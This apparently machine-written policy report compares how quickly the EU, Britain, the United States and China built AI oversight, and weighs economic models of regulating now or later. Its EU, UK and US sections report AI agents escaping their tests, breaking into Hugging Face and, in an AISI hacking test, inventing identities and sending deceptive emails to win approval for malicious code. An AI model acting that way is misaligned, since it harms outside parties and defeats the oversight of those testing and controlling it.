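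The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. This overlapped the steps, as the simultaneity argument recommends. That argument's invented example allowed 12 months for standards, but more than three years after the request, late standards were still delaying the law.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package known as the Omnibus. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that, according to the amendments, the original date was unworkable because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were set up slowly. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to 2 August 2028, more than seven years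 after the Commission proposed the Act.

There is a decent case for the delay, since without it companies would have paid lawyers to guess what the rules required, and national authorities that barely existed could not have told them whether they had guessed correctly. But the delay also reduces what the Act will cover. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 may avoid the new duties by leaving the system alone. The extra months let more systems become established before the rules apply and give companies a reason to buy early.

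The Omnibus moved faster on a narrower problem, banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, from 2 December 2026. In January 2026, users of the social network X had made such images with its AI tool Grok, and the images had appeared on the site. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened a formal investigation that same month under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. The Commission took less than a month to act with its existing powers, while the specific ban took about eleven months. That is still quick for the EU, and it helped that almost everyone already agreed about the harm.

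### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers over general-purpose models within a month of gaining them, though sources differ on the exact date. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, date the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model developers, so he probably saw some of the requests. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies.

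Under the requests, more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks had to explain how they complied with copyright law. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to describe their security, their use of outside testers and their monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the companies at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

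It is debatable whether this was a binding act. Mätzler points out that the Office titled the document "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for some of the AI systems the Office oversees, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, but any answer it gives must be accurate. But a developer of general-purpose models that ignores a request risks the full fine of 3% of turnover. On that basis the requests count as binding, and they came 64 months after the Commission proposed the Act.

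On 6 November, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about cases in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. A few days later, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

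The specific questions came almost four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If new models kept appearing at the rate in METR's log, about seven came out during that time.

The Office may also face a legal challenge if it goes further. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents escaped during the companies' own tests, but the Act mainly governs what companies put on the market.

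Campaigners want the Office to be bolder. Chloé Touzet, of the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She advised the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several organisations and researchers urged the EU to follow its questions with tests of the models and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also said that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

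By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine for a model developer and ordered no model off the market. Four months is too short to call that a failure, given that America's first aviation inspectors also let most violators off. But politics may slow the next step. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay a "very big price". A first fine under the AI Act would probably also fall on an American company.

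### The United Kingdom

The British government announced an expert taskforce on AI models on 24 April 2023, with £100 million to spend. In June, it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. By September he had recruited several well-known researchers. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

Transformer reports that by August 2025 AISI employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. Its total staff was then twice the size of the AI Office's, although AISI had no law to administer. It could pay above normal civil-service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Hogarth said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI's starting budget was more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the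 AI Office for AISI in 2025, though one of the Office's early hires had come from AISI.

Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before the model's release in June 2024, fourteen months after the government announced the taskforce. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In late July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, AI agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, in 10 of 122 runs. Wright recounts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it invented identities and sent deceptive emails to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had failed to keep the agents inside the test, but it discovered the failure itself and published a report within days, on 4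 August, whereas the Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers.

AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. It tests what companies agree to give it. Anthropic has reportedly decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. If so, AISI can do little except object and test the model once it is available. Whatever the company's reasons, this loss of access would be serious because an earlier Anthropic model behaved badly in AISI's own tests.

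The government could ask Parliament for such powers, and in July 2024 it said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. By autumn 2026 it still preferred practical guidance to AI-specific law, according to the law firm TLT (2026). Because ministers have chosen not to try, we can infer little from Britain's lack of these powers about how long they take to create. One argument for the ministers' choice is that companies may share more with researchers who cannot fine them, though this gets weaker each time a company declines to share information. AISI might have seen less in its early years if it had been a regulator.

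### The United States

The US federal government obtained a binding power over AI developers faster than the EU did, but it did so through an executive order, which a later president can quickly revoke. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Three months later, in late January 2024, the White House said that the department was using this authority. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

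The federal testing body has lasted longer. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. By April 2024 the institute had a director and a technical leadership team that included Paul Christiano, the researcher with the very short takeover forecast. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test models before release. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, less than a tenth of AISI's initial funding, though that funding was meant to last more than a year.

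The Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. CAISI published a critical study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September. It did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because the company publishes its models' weights. The institute's expertise lasted longer than the legal power, perhaps because voluntary testing gave companies little reason to lobby against the institute. CAISI still depends on voluntary agreements for early access to American models.

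Congress has not passed a statute on frontier models, so the states have written the binding rules. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and companies had to comply from 1 January 2026, three months later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, about a year after she signed it. Illinois also has a law, SB 315.

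SB 53 could start so soon because it requires very little of the state. Large developers must publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and then follow it. They must also report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state does not have to test models or approve their release, so California did not need to hire inspectors first. The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's financial regulator, which is one reason to allow more time.

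The three-month count also leaves out the time before the signature. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it that September, and SB 53 is its milder successor. California imposed its first duties almost 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

States can also use existing laws. TLT reports that Florida is using a child-safety lawsuit to seek restrictions on OpenAI's future model development. If a court granted them, these restrictions could constrain a frontier developer more than any of the new statutes has, although judges have no testing staff of their own.

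### China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issues rules much faster than Western legislatures pass laws. Its deep-synthesis rules took effect in January 2023, a year after the first draft. It moved faster on generative AI, publishing draft measures on 11 April 2023, taking comments for a month and bringing the final version into force by mid-August.

One month of comments was enough to change the text. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful, which no developer could do. The final version requires them to take effective steps to improve the data. A fast process therefore still allowed for correction, at least where the government also wanted its AI companies to succeed.

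The CAC could do this because it already policed online content and, since March 2022, had required companies to register the algorithms that recommend videos and news. It could also issue the measures with other ministries, without a vote in the legislature. By contrast, the State Council, China's cabinet, put a full AI law in its legislative plan for 2023, but two years later the legislature still had no draft to consider. The CAC's four months should therefore be compared with the time an existing Western agency takes to write a rule, which for OSHA averaged nearly eight years.

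The measures had an immediate effect. A company whose service could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register before opening it to the public. Baidu and several other companies received approval and launched their chatbots to everyone at the end of August 2023. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services.

Much less is known about punishment. In June 2025 the CAC announced that a campaign begun in April had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, including apps and small programs that run inside other apps. The agency's own figures show that it can remove products in large numbers, but they do not separate cases involving dangerous capabilities from those involving missing registrations or forbidden content. Earlier, in 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man for using ChatGPT to invent a story about a fatal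 train crash, but he was a user, not a developer.

The Chinese measures also leave a large gap in the oversight of frontier models. They cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without doing so. A developer that used a new model only to build the next one would fall outside them. The security assessments deal heavily with political content, an area where the CAC has long experience. It is much less clear whether the CAC could judge if a model might escape from a test or help someone build a weapon.

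### Gaining expertise and gaining power

A minister with a budget can hire experts almost at once if the hiring rules allow it. Britain had its first specialists within five months, and the United States within about six. Legal power takes longer when a legislature must approve it, because companies have time to object and politicians have other priorities. Executive orders avoid that wait but can be repealed quickly.

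The AI Office now has the powers that AISI lacks, but too few experts to use them fully. Roughly 40 people can do useful work on a handful of companies, but they would struggle to check every declaration that the Act requires.

The British gap may be quicker to close than the EU's. A British government with a secure majority could probably pass a short bill within a year or so, and AISI already has the staff to carry it out. The EU would have to loosen its hiring rules and raise pay, both of which affect the rest of its civil service. But the British government has had experts since 2023 without deciding to give them powers, so it may not pass such a bill even if it easily could.

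The table counts months from the decision or proposal that began each effort, and this choice of starting point strongly affects the comparison. The EU looks slowest partly because it started first, with a law that covers far more than frontier models. If the count starts at the release of ChatGPT instead, the EU took 44 months to give the Commission the power to fine model developers. China looks fast partly because its count starts long after the CAC was founded.

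| | Starting point | Legal mandate | First expert staff | First binding act | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | 39 months | About 38 months, when the AI Office opened | 64 months, information requests | None announced after 67 months |
| United Kingdom | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | No statutory powers | Under 5 months | None | None |
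| United States (federal) | Executive order, October 2023 | Immediate, revoked after 15 months | About 6 months | 3 months, reports on safety tests | None known before the order ended |
| China | Draft generative AI measures, April 2023 | Existing regulator | Existing staff, expertise on frontier risks unclear | 3 months, final measures issued | 26 months at most |

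## Should governments wait for better evidence before acting?

The European Commission proposed its AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and EU legislators have been revising the law ever since. A government that has not yet legislated might reasonably wait. In two years it would know more about how AI affects people, and it would not have a bad law to repeal.

When a decision is hard to reverse, waiting preserves the chance to make it with better information. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting. Laws are hard to reverse, which is a reason to delay them. But AI adoption may also be hard to reverse, which is a reason to slow it. People who disagree about waiting often disagree about which of the two is harder to reverse.

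### The case for waiting

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer advocates what he calls "permissionless innovation". In *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014, he argues that people will get fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth if innovators must first win officials' approval. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the AI policy he favours as enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself through voluntary standards.

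Thierer argues against the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes him as saying that trains, cars and planes would all have failed that test, and that only trial and error made them safer. The history of American aviation partly supports him, since the industry grew without federal rules, but its companies eventually asked for some. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) concedes that the precautionary principle is often less rigid than its critics suggest, and that neither side has a widely shared definition of technological harm.

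Early rules often aim at the wrong thing. In 1992 the US Congress worried that digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of albums. The Audio Home Recording Act required the recorders to block copies of copies and put a levy on the machines and on blank media. It did not cover ordinary computers, and within a few years people were copying music on those instead. Winter and Bullock say the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) suggests that the Act's chapter, which is still in force, may be the quaintest in American copyright law.

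The Act is stronger evidence that legislators predict badly than that their bad predictions are disastrous, because a law that fails to cover most of a market doesn't burden much of it.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a common way for such laws to fail. Legislators cannot measure what they care about, so they write the rule around something they can measure, which then stops tracking their goal. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the full cost was closer to the threshold, but Winter and Bullock are probably right that the threshold would have missed models it was meant to cover.

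Agencies also find it hard to correct their mistakes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes "ossification", in which the procedures for changing a rule become so burdensome that the agency keeps the old one, as OSHA did with most of its early standards.

Rules may help the companies that already dominate the market. A large developer can spread the cost of compliance lawyers over far more customers than a start-up can. An agency with no experts of its own may also have to ask the industry how to regulate it, and the largest companies can send the most people to those meetings. That lack of expertise is a reason to hire experts before writing rules, but it doesn't justify delaying both.

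The last drawback is the hardest to see, because it consists of products that nobody makes. Winter and Bullock, who do not share Thierer's conclusion, think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Even the prospect of a stricter law can discourage inventors. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible.

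### If time alone brings knowledge

AI will keep spreading while governments wait to regulate it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast it should spread while nobody knows whether it is dangerous. The paper models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster.

The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. In their numerical example, the chance of this is 20% at the start, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. It would damage every sector that uses the technology, with losses of between one and five times the sector's output. Half of those sectors cannot switch back to the old technology.

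As years pass without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the chance that one is still to come falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The planner lets a sector switch to the technology once the extra output it would gain outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the sector is to be stuck, and how much damage it would then suffer, so the least dangerous sectors switch first.

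In this model, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Adoption should take longer in the second case because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. The first sectors would still switch sooner with the technology that adds more growth, after about 9 years rather than 18. When the possible damage is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

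Private firms would switch to a new technology too early, because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, though it must know roughly which sectors those are. They see a similar approach in the EU's list of high-risk uses.

Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain, so the 60 years is not a forecast. Their result also depends on the simplifying assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

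### If knowledge comes only from use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed that assumption. In his two-period model, people can discover that AI is harmful only by using it, and wider use in the first period makes that discovery more likely. He calls the alternative, in which people learn about harm without using AI, "lab learning".

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that universal use of AI brings a net gain of 100 per period if AI is safe and a net loss of 200 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 35%. The expected result of one period of universal use is then a loss of 5. The table gives the expected total over two periods. Where evidence comes only from use, universal use reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, while half-use has a 50% chance of revealing a harm that exists. Where evidence comes with time alone,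 the answer is known for certain after the first period.

| Can AI be withdrawn? | How people learn of harm | Use everywhere now | Use in half of places now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only through use | 60 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Yes | Through time alone | 60 | 62.5 | 65 |
| No | Only through use | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| No | Through time alone | −10 | 27.5 | 65 |

If people can learn about AI only by using it, and can withdraw it later, they should use it everywhere at once. They lose 5 on average in the first period, but finding out whether to continue is worth 65 in the second. If they would learn the same thing by waiting, they should wait and avoid the loss. If they cannot withdraw AI and can learn only by using it, a limited trial is the best of these choices. Gans similarly finds that a planner who starts out pessimistic may still want some early use to learn from it.

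Testers can find out before release whether an AI model can break into computers, but not whether students who use it for years will learn less, because students and teachers will change their behaviour in response. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that Gans thinks people can assess only in the real world.

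Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine early action with learning. In their model, regulators do best in the worst case by capping how much a technology can grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a trial before release for some systems, after which the regulator releases or withdraws the system. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also supports small experiments and prefers them to a pause in development.

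His argument for speed doesn't apply to every harm. He was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and set aside the more extreme risks. Learning from a catastrophe is of little use to people who can't recover from it. Even ordinary harms can take longer to appear than his model allows, as banking crises did after governments freed interest rates.

For governments, the more important assumption in these models is that the planner always sees the harm and withdraws the technology at once. If nobody could do either, using AI everywhere would be worth −10 instead of 60, even in the top row of the table. All of the benefit of moving fast comes from being able to notice the harm and act on it, which takes staff, information and legal powers. Gans's argument for faster adoption therefore depends on a regulator that many governments do not yet have.

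### Capacity first, rules later

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that a government can prepare to regulate while it waits to write the rules. *Radical Optionality*, which they published in April 2026, rests on four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will build "transformative" AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
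2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

They conclude that governments should avoid heavy restrictions for now and build the capacity to impose good ones later. That capacity includes duties on developers to report safety information, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, specialist staff and better security for model weights. They would not ban AI research or make developers prove a system safe before building it.

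They don't try to prove the first premise. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, would probably dispute it. But specialists would be useful even if the sceptics are right, since today's models already raise questions that most governments cannot answer. The fourth premise fits the history of earlier regulators, though Britain's taskforce hired its first experts within months.

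Winter and Bullock go too far in arguing that governments should spend almost without limit because even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the expense. Nearly any proposal would pass that test. Their reasoning also resembles the argument that a tiny chance of infinite harm justifies any precaution, which they find unhelpful when advocates of strict regulation make it. A budget on the scale of the British taskforce's is easier to defend.

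Winter and Bullock make the stronger claim that building capacity would have a "negligible" impact on innovation. Their example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, which they say would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. This leaves out the work of preparing and securing the information in the email. Still, developers already did much of that work, and Winter and Bullock report that none of the companies the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea. That is decent evidence that the burden on the largest developers would have been small.

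Other items on their list would have greater drawbacks. Winter and Bullock accept that audits are more burdensome than reports, and that badly drafted whistleblower laws could help employees take trade secrets with them. Compulsory tests before release could delay a developer that often brings out new models, and an office that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target for spies. The total harm to innovation seems small, but Winter and Bullock's evidence doesn't support calling it "negligible", because it includes no measurement of that harm.

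### Offices that are ignored, and offices that look for work

A company can ignore an office that has experts but no powers, as Anthropic reportedly did when it withheld a model from Britain's AI Security Institute. Winter and Bullock's proposal would partly avoid this problem by making reporting compulsory. Governments could then force a company to disclose information, but not yet to change its product.

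An office might still learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to stop its release until the legislature acted. Winter and Bullock chose not to recommend broader emergency powers because they fear governments would abuse them. They cite a dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War misused such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. One way to shorten the delay, which they mention briefly, is for the legislature to approve a rule in advance that takes effect only if a stated condition is met.

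The opposite worry is that an office with staff and a budget will look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and rely on elected politicians to keep agencies in check. So far the newest offices have been restrained. Britain's institute has grown large without gaining any power over companies, and the EU's AI Office has announced no fines. A few years are too short to judge, however. If an office becomes a nuisance, a legislature can usually cut its budget at the next annual vote, whereas a rule stays in force until somebody repeals it.

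### What to do now and what to put off

An invented example shows why the best time to hire may be earlier than the best time to write rules. A government has ten years to deal with a harm. All amounts are in millions of pounds.

- The right rule is worth 100 a year, after the cost of complying with it.
- A wrong rule does no good and costs 40 a year.
- A rule written today has a one in four chance of being right.
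- Specialists with access to companies' records cost 10 a year, and they need three years to find out which rule is right.
- If a wrong rule is already in force, replacing it takes another two years, because companies have built their products around it.

| Strategy | Expected value of the rule | Cost of staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rule now, hire nobody | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Write the rule now, hire now | 475 | 100 | 375 |
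| Hire now, write the rule after year 3 | 700 | 100 | 600 |
| Hire after year 3, write the rule after year 6 | 400 | 70 | 330 |

The government does best if it hires at once and writes the rule later. Hiring three years early costs an extra 30 and brings forward 300 of benefit, so it is worthwhile as long as the chance that the harm is real is above 10%. If AI became too entrenched to regulate after year five, a government that had delayed hiring would get no benefit from its spending.

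Governments urgently need access to information for the same reason they need staff. Without companies' records, the specialists might not find the right rule in three years, and they can't later collect data that nobody kept.

Even with these numbers, the government should write the rule now, and hire as well, if it has a better than 57% chance of picking the right one. The EU was in roughly that position when it banned AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images. The case for waiting is also weaker if a wrong rule would be cheap to comply with and easy to replace.

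Better evidence can make a rule less expensive as well as more accurate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that limits the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI without knowing how much protection safety research provides. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services if the regulator has to plan for research being far less productive than the central estimate, but they need lose only 4.1% if it can rely on that estimate. The model uses forecasters' judgements because nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

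### A developer changes its position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the best-known advocates of waiting for evidence, now thinks the evidence has come. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why he changed his position. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic suspected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it could not tell what form the risks would take. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. The company therefore supported laws, including California's SB 53, that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, so that later laws could draw on those disclosures.

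By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here", mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security. He now wants compulsory independent tests for models above a threshold of computing power, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, which he compares to the FAA's oversight of aircraft. He would still put off harsher measures, like those for nuclear materials, until the dangers justify them. By September, however, he was also calling for slower development.

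Amodei has a commercial interest in how AI is regulated. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, a step companies take before offering shares to the public. Anthropic has also drafted its own bill on testing and plans to put substantial money behind it. Opponents of early rules warn that they favor incumbents, and a rich developer can afford compulsory tests more easily than a smaller rival. But the bill would also let the government block Anthropic's own models. Amodei's interest does not make him wrong about the risks, but it is a good reason to examine who would set the threshold and choose the testers.

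It is doubtful that his earlier policy produced the evidence that changed his mind. SB 53's duties began only in January 2026, and his main example is a model his own company built. He also worries that governments' current steps are at least a year behind the technology.

The United States had also built little capacity while it waited, and its federal testing institute still depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. Amodei would let private organisations run the tests, but the government would have to authorise and inspect those organisations, and it has not yet hired the specialists it would need to do so.

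## Does a crisis speed up institution-building enough?

Amodei changed his position after seeing what one new model could do. Many people expect governments to behave the same way, doing little until something goes wrong and then acting fast. If so, lead times from ordinary years may be a poor guide to how quickly a government could build an AI regulator in a crisis.

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of such moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing officials, lobbyists and congressional staff about health and transport. He found that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. The public notices a problem because of an accident or an alarming statistic. Specialists work on proposals for years, often without attracting attention. Political will changes with elections and the public mood. A new law becomes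 likely when all three come together, usually because a persistent advocate has been waiting to connect them. Kingdon called this a policy window, and he thought it rarely stayed open for long.

A policy window is the period when politicians are willing to act. It may not overlap with the window in the earlier calculations, which is the period when there is still time to act.

A crisis gives legislators a problem to solve and sometimes the political will, but not a carefully drafted bill or people who know how to apply it. Legislators in a hurry therefore tend to use whatever already exists.

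### What three crises produced

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had not tested the mixture for safety. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to seize the remaining bottles for mislabeling, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this product did not.

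President Roosevelt signed a new drug law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the FDA learned of the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide. From that day a company had to show the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress could move this fast because it had been arguing over a bill since 1933 and because the FDA already had inspectors and chemists. But supporters of the bill added the safety requirement only after the deaths. Companies still did not have to prove that a drug worked, and they could start selling it if the FDA raised no objection in time. Congress fixed both weaknesses in 1962. Haste may partly explain them, though five years of lobbying had already weakened other parts of the bill.

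Congress passed a law much faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001. US airlines had been paying private companies to screen passengers, and government auditors had criticised the results for years. A 1996 law required the FAA to start certifying these companies, but the agency had not finished the rule by the time of the attacks. President Bush signed the law creating the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks. It gave the new agency a year to put federal screeners in more than 400 airports.

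The TSA met that deadline by hiring more than 50,000 people, but the rush drove up the cost of its main recruitment contract from about $104 million to more than $700 million. The agency also put many screeners to work before it had finished checking their backgrounds, and later had to dismiss more than a thousand of them. Some airports missed a separate deadline for scanning all checked bags for explosives because their machines were not yet installed.

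It would be hard to staff an AI regulator the way the TSA hired screeners. A new screener needed about a week of classroom training and some more on the job. The EU's AI Office took two years to reach 145 staff.

In the euro crisis, governments took longer and prepared more carefully. Weak banks and indebted governments were making each other's problems worse, and national supervisors had often been slow to expose trouble at their own banks. On 29 June 2012 the leaders of the euro countries agreed that the European Central Bank (ECB) should supervise banks. The EU passed the law for this in October 2013, and the ECB took charge of about 120 of the largest banking groups on 4 November 2014, just over 28 months after the leaders' decision.

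A treaty clause from 1992 already allowed governments to give the ECB supervisory tasks, so no country had to ratify a new treaty. The ECB also recruited many of its supervisors from national authorities, and it examined the books of 130 banks in the year before its powers began. Using the old clause saved years but left an awkward structure in which the council that sets interest rates also has the final say on supervision. Governments put off the most divisive reform, common deposit insurance, and still had not agreed on it ten years later. By the time the ECB took over, the worst of the crisis had passed.

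In each case the crisis ended years of political delay, but it did less to shorten the practical work that followed, which went quickly only where an agency already existed or the staff were easy to train. The 1956 aviation collision also led to a new agency in two and a half years, largely because the new agency took over an existing one.

The TSA's screeners were in place 14 months after the September 11 attacks. If the time horizon of AI models kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about fifteenfold in 14 months. An AI regulator built at the same speed would start out overseeing models very different from the ones that caused the alarm.

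### The American response to Mythos

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that the Trump administration had taken a more hands-off approach to AI until then. The model's ability to exploit security flaws worried the government and Wall Street. On 2 June, between 33 and 62 days after the April release, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models.

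Trump had planned to sign the AI executive order on 20 May, but he called off the ceremony after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. He signed the order only 13 days later, but the text was weaker. An earlier draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before other partners, and the final order gives it up to 30. According to Gold, many AI companies wanted the shorter period because they develop models so quickly.

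Sharing a model is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Its deadlines apply to federal agencies, which had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and 60 days to design the voluntary scheme and a secret test of models' hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to qualify. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* adds that the order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

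This was a quick response by government standards, and the test could become regulatory capacity, since the NSA has its own experts. But the test covers hacking and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control. The technology also kept spreading. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, Anthropic announced on the day Trump signed the order that it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

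### After the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the order's 30-day deadline and before its 60-day one. Even if officials had finished the voluntary scheme, it would probably have made little difference, because it lets the government examine models before release, and these agents escaped during one of OpenAI's own tests.

Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. The days in the table run from that date, except for the June order, where they run from the release of Mythos.

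| Federal response in 2026 | Days taken | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | 33 to 62 | Binding tasks for agencies, voluntary for developers |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, 25 September | 71 | An announcement of future talks |
| White House Accord, 29 September | 75 | Informal pressure and company promises |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | 80 | Coordination, with a report to follow |
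| Justice Department task force, 13 October | 89 | Coordination of existing legal powers |
| New law on frontier developers | None after 138 days | No new binding powers |

The break-in was only one cause of these steps. Other OpenAI agents escaped their constraints in the following months, and by September some developers were calling for a slowdown. The day counts therefore show when the government acted, but only roughly how fast it responded to the break-in.

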